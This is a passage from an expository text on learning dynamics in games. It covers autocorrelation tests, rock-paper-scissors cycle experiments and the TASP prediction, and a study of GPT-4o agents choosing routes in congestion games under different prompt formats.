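
Experimenters can observe players' moves but not their probabilities of choosing each move, so Pangallo and colleagues propose a test based on autocorrelation, the correlation between a player's move in one round and their move some rounds later. In a cyclic game with an unstable rest point, players favour one action for a while and then the other, so the autocorrelation decays slowly. With a stable rest point, they found no autocorrelation. Their two examples are the lopsided game at β = 1 and at β = 0.1.

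A calculation for Matching Pennies supports the second half of the test when memory is short. At α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the correlation between successive moves is about 0.02, and an experimenter would need several thousand rounds to distinguish it from zero. With longer memory, at α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the rest point is also stable, but the correlation is roughly a quarter and stays positive for more than ten rounds. A lack of autocorrelation is therefore good evidence of a stable rest point, but slowly decaying autocorrelation could come from either an unstable rest point or long memory with noise.

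People's moves are often autocorrelated. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010), in *Testing the TASP*, describe Brown and Rosenthal's reanalysis of a 1987 experiment, in which average play converged to the mixed equilibrium but individual moves were significantly autocorrelated. Most later experiments had similar results. Professional tennis and soccer players are exceptions, though researchers disagree about whether they still avoid autocorrelation in the laboratory.

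Habit can produce the same pattern without any cycle, as we saw with players who differ in their habits. A more convincing design compares two games that share an equilibrium, where learning theory predicts that the equilibrium is stable in one game and unstable in the other.

### Cycles in the laboratory

Cheung and Friedman (1997) tested a population version of weighted stochastic fictitious play in the group-matching experiment mentioned earlier. Pangallo and colleagues report that Cheung and Friedman also showed theoretically that play switches between convergence and cycling at a certain value of β.

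Early comparisons of stable and unstable games found only modest differences. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006) had fixed pairs play one of two three-action games, at high or low stakes. Average play was close to equilibrium in every treatment, and the data showed strong cycles. Hoffman and colleagues (2012) ran 30 sessions of rock-paper-scissors in which eight people played 100 rounds against the whole group. Average play was again near equilibrium, and they reported no cycles.

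Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, found clear cycles by letting people adjust almost continuously. The only Nash equilibrium in every game is a quarter rock, a quarter paper and half scissors, which earns 48 points. In the stable game, a win earns 30 to 60 points more than a tie, and a loss earns 6 to 12 points less. In the unstable game, these numbers are swapped. A second unstable game reverses the order in which the actions beat one another.

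The experiment had 11 sessions, each with eight people and 25 three-minute periods. Everyone played against the current average of the group, and a coloured map on the screen showed what every possible mixture would earn. In two treatments, people could change their mixture at any moment. The change was instant in one, while in the other a full change from one pure strategy to another took ten seconds. In the remaining two treatments, people chose once every nine seconds, picking a mixture in one and a single action in the other.

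In the slow treatment, the group's average mixture circled the equilibrium about ten times per period, in the direction best-response learning implies. In the reversed game it circled the other way. Cycles were larger in the unstable game than in the stable one under all four treatments. In the stable game with nine-second rounds, there was no significant rotation in either direction.

In theory, the cycles in the stable game should die out, but they did not. With continuous adjustment, they usually shrank from the first period of a block to the last, then persisted at a distance of about 0.1 from equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjusted in steps large enough to keep the cycles going. Noise-driven oscillation fits just as well, since individual choices can move the average in a group of eight. Running the same game with larger groups would help separate the two explanations,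 because the noise would necessarily shrink but the effect of large steps might not.

The clearest cycles came from a setting that resembles the theory's, where players could see forgone payoffs and opponents' average play, and steps were small. Wang, Xu and Zhou also found cycles in ordinary rounds, but these are harder to detect.

### Average play when the equilibrium is unstable

The long-run average of play may be predictable even if play never settles. In *Learning in games with unstable equilibria*, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) showed that under weighted stochastic fictitious play in games with unstable mixed equilibria, the time average of play often converges while strategies and beliefs keep cycling.

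The prediction is easiest to see when players have long memories and almost always choose the best reply. Players then move towards the best reply to current beliefs until another action becomes better, and in the unstable rock-paper-scissors game this path traces out a triangle. Its corners are at 69% rock, 78% paper and 89% scissors. In 1964 Shapley gave the first example of learning that fails to converge in this way, so the average position along the path is called the TASP, for "time average of the Shapley polygon".

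The TASP can differ from the Nash equilibrium because players forget. In the route-choice game, forgetting shifted average traffic by α/a times the average log-odds. Here the log-odds become very large while players stay on one action for a long time, so a similar shift remains even when players forget slowly.

The 2013 experiment tested the prediction against the Nash equilibrium:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
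|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 48 |
| TASP, unstable game | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 51.1 |
| **Unstable game** | | | | |
| Continuous, instant | 0.247 | 0.318 | 0.435 | 49.8 |
| Continuous, slow | 0.228 | 0.281 | 0.491 | 49.1 |
| Rounds, mixtures allowed | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.433 | 49.7 |
| Rounds, single actions | 0.205 | 0.337 | 0.458 | 50.7 |
| **Stable game** | | | | |
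| Continuous, instant | 0.226 | 0.269 | 0.504 | 47.6 |
| Continuous, slow | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.500 | 48.0 |
| Rounds, mixtures allowed | 0.242 | 0.294 | 0.464 | 48.0 |
| Rounds, single actions | 0.247 | 0.320 | 0.433 | 47.6 |

Cason and colleagues conclude that the TASP predicts average play in the unstable game better than the Nash equilibrium. Payoffs were significantly higher in the unstable game than in the stable game, as the TASP implies. In the reversed game, people played rock 30% of the time and paper 24%, close to its TASP of 31% and 24%. The Nash equilibrium predicts equal shares of rock and paper.

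The bottom two rows weaken the case for the prediction. In the stable game with nine-second rounds, average play was closer to the unstable game's TASP than to the Nash equilibrium, although the TASP should not apply there. Something other than instability may lead people to overplay paper when they choose in rounds. The reversed game therefore provides stronger evidence than the match in the other unstable treatments.

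Cason and colleagues ran a more dramatic test in 2010 by adding a fourth action, Dumb, which is never the best reply to a pure strategy. Players choose Dumb half the time in the Nash equilibrium of both their games, but the TASP gives it no weight in the unstable game. In each of 12 sessions, 12 people played 80 rounds against randomly chosen opponents and earned either $5 or $2 per 100 points.

| Share choosing Dumb | Stable game | Unstable game |
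|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 37.8% | 26.3% |
| Low stakes | 42.0% | 36.8% |

People chose Dumb least in the unstable game with high stakes, as the TASP implies, but they still chose it often. Quantal response equilibrium allows any share of Dumb between 25% and 50%, but at a given sensitivity it predicts the same share in both games. In six longer sessions at high stakes, the fitted long-run share of Dumb was again lower in the unstable game, at about 32% compared with 56% in the stable one.

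The learning rules fitted to these choices do not explain why play differed between the two games. The EWA estimates of δ are near zero, and those of β are well below the critical value of about 0.17 at which the unstable game should start to cycle. In simulations, reinforcement learners chose Dumb about 30% to 35% of the time in both games. Subjects reacted to the difference between the games in the direction belief learning predicts, but players with the fitted parameters should not have reacted to it.

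Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2020) later extended the comparison to markets in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*. They found that the distribution of prices was close to the Nash prediction when that prediction was stable in theory, and skewed towards higher prices when it was not.

### Language-model agents choosing routes

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) also tested AI agents in repeated routing games. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, they had 18 copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, choose routes for 40 rounds, using the rules of an experiment that Rapoport and colleagues ran with 18 people. The first game has two identical routes, each costing 210 plus 10 for every driver on it. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and everyone pays 300. The second game adds a bridge that creates a third route. Whatever the others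 do, each driver does at least as well by taking the new route, so in equilibrium all 18 take it and everyone pays 360.

Goodyear and colleagues varied how the prompt described past rounds. It gave a full transcript or a summary, payoffs or regrets relative to the best route, and everyone's choices or only the agent's own. For comparison, they simulated two learning algorithms. Multiplicative weights, which is the Galla-Farmer rule with α = 0, uses the payoffs of all routes, while EXP3 uses only the payoff received.

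| Players in the second game | Average number on the bridge route, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 18 |
| GPT-4o: summary, regrets, own choices | 17.7 |
| People | 14.8 |
| Multiplicative weights | 13.9 |
| EXP3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o: summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o: transcript, payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 |

In the first game, average traffic was close to nine on each route under almost every format, but these averages hid large swings. With full transcripts, only about 15% of the agents were on the less crowded route in a typical round, compared with about 40% with summaries. Drivers who all react to the same jam overshoot in a similar way. Goodyear and colleagues noticed that agents with transcripts often considered only the previous round in their reasoning, which in EWA would correspond to α near 1.

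Multiplicative weights could hardly have overshot in this experiment. With a learning rate of 0.75 and payoffs divided by 400, the population intensity of choice a from the route-choice section is about 0.7, far below the threshold of 8 for drivers who forget nothing. The comparison shows that some agents were less stable than a slow learner, but it gives little evidence of how multiplicative weights would behave at a higher learning rate.

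Nobody fitted EWA to these agents, so the study gives no estimate of α, β or δ. Its results suggest that any estimate would depend on the prompt as well as the model. The agents in the last two rows of the table received the same information in different formats, and one group used the bridge more than twice as often as the other.

The game is also poorly suited to estimating δ. Multiplicative weights gives forgone payoffs full weight and EXP3 does not use them, yet the two differed by less than 0.1 of a driver in the second game. Regrets brought the agents closer to equilibrium in that game, which could mean that they learned from forgone payoffs or that they stayed on a route once its regret was low. A Prisoner's Dilemma that starts from cooperation would separate these learners more clearly, since δ affects whether cooperation lasts.
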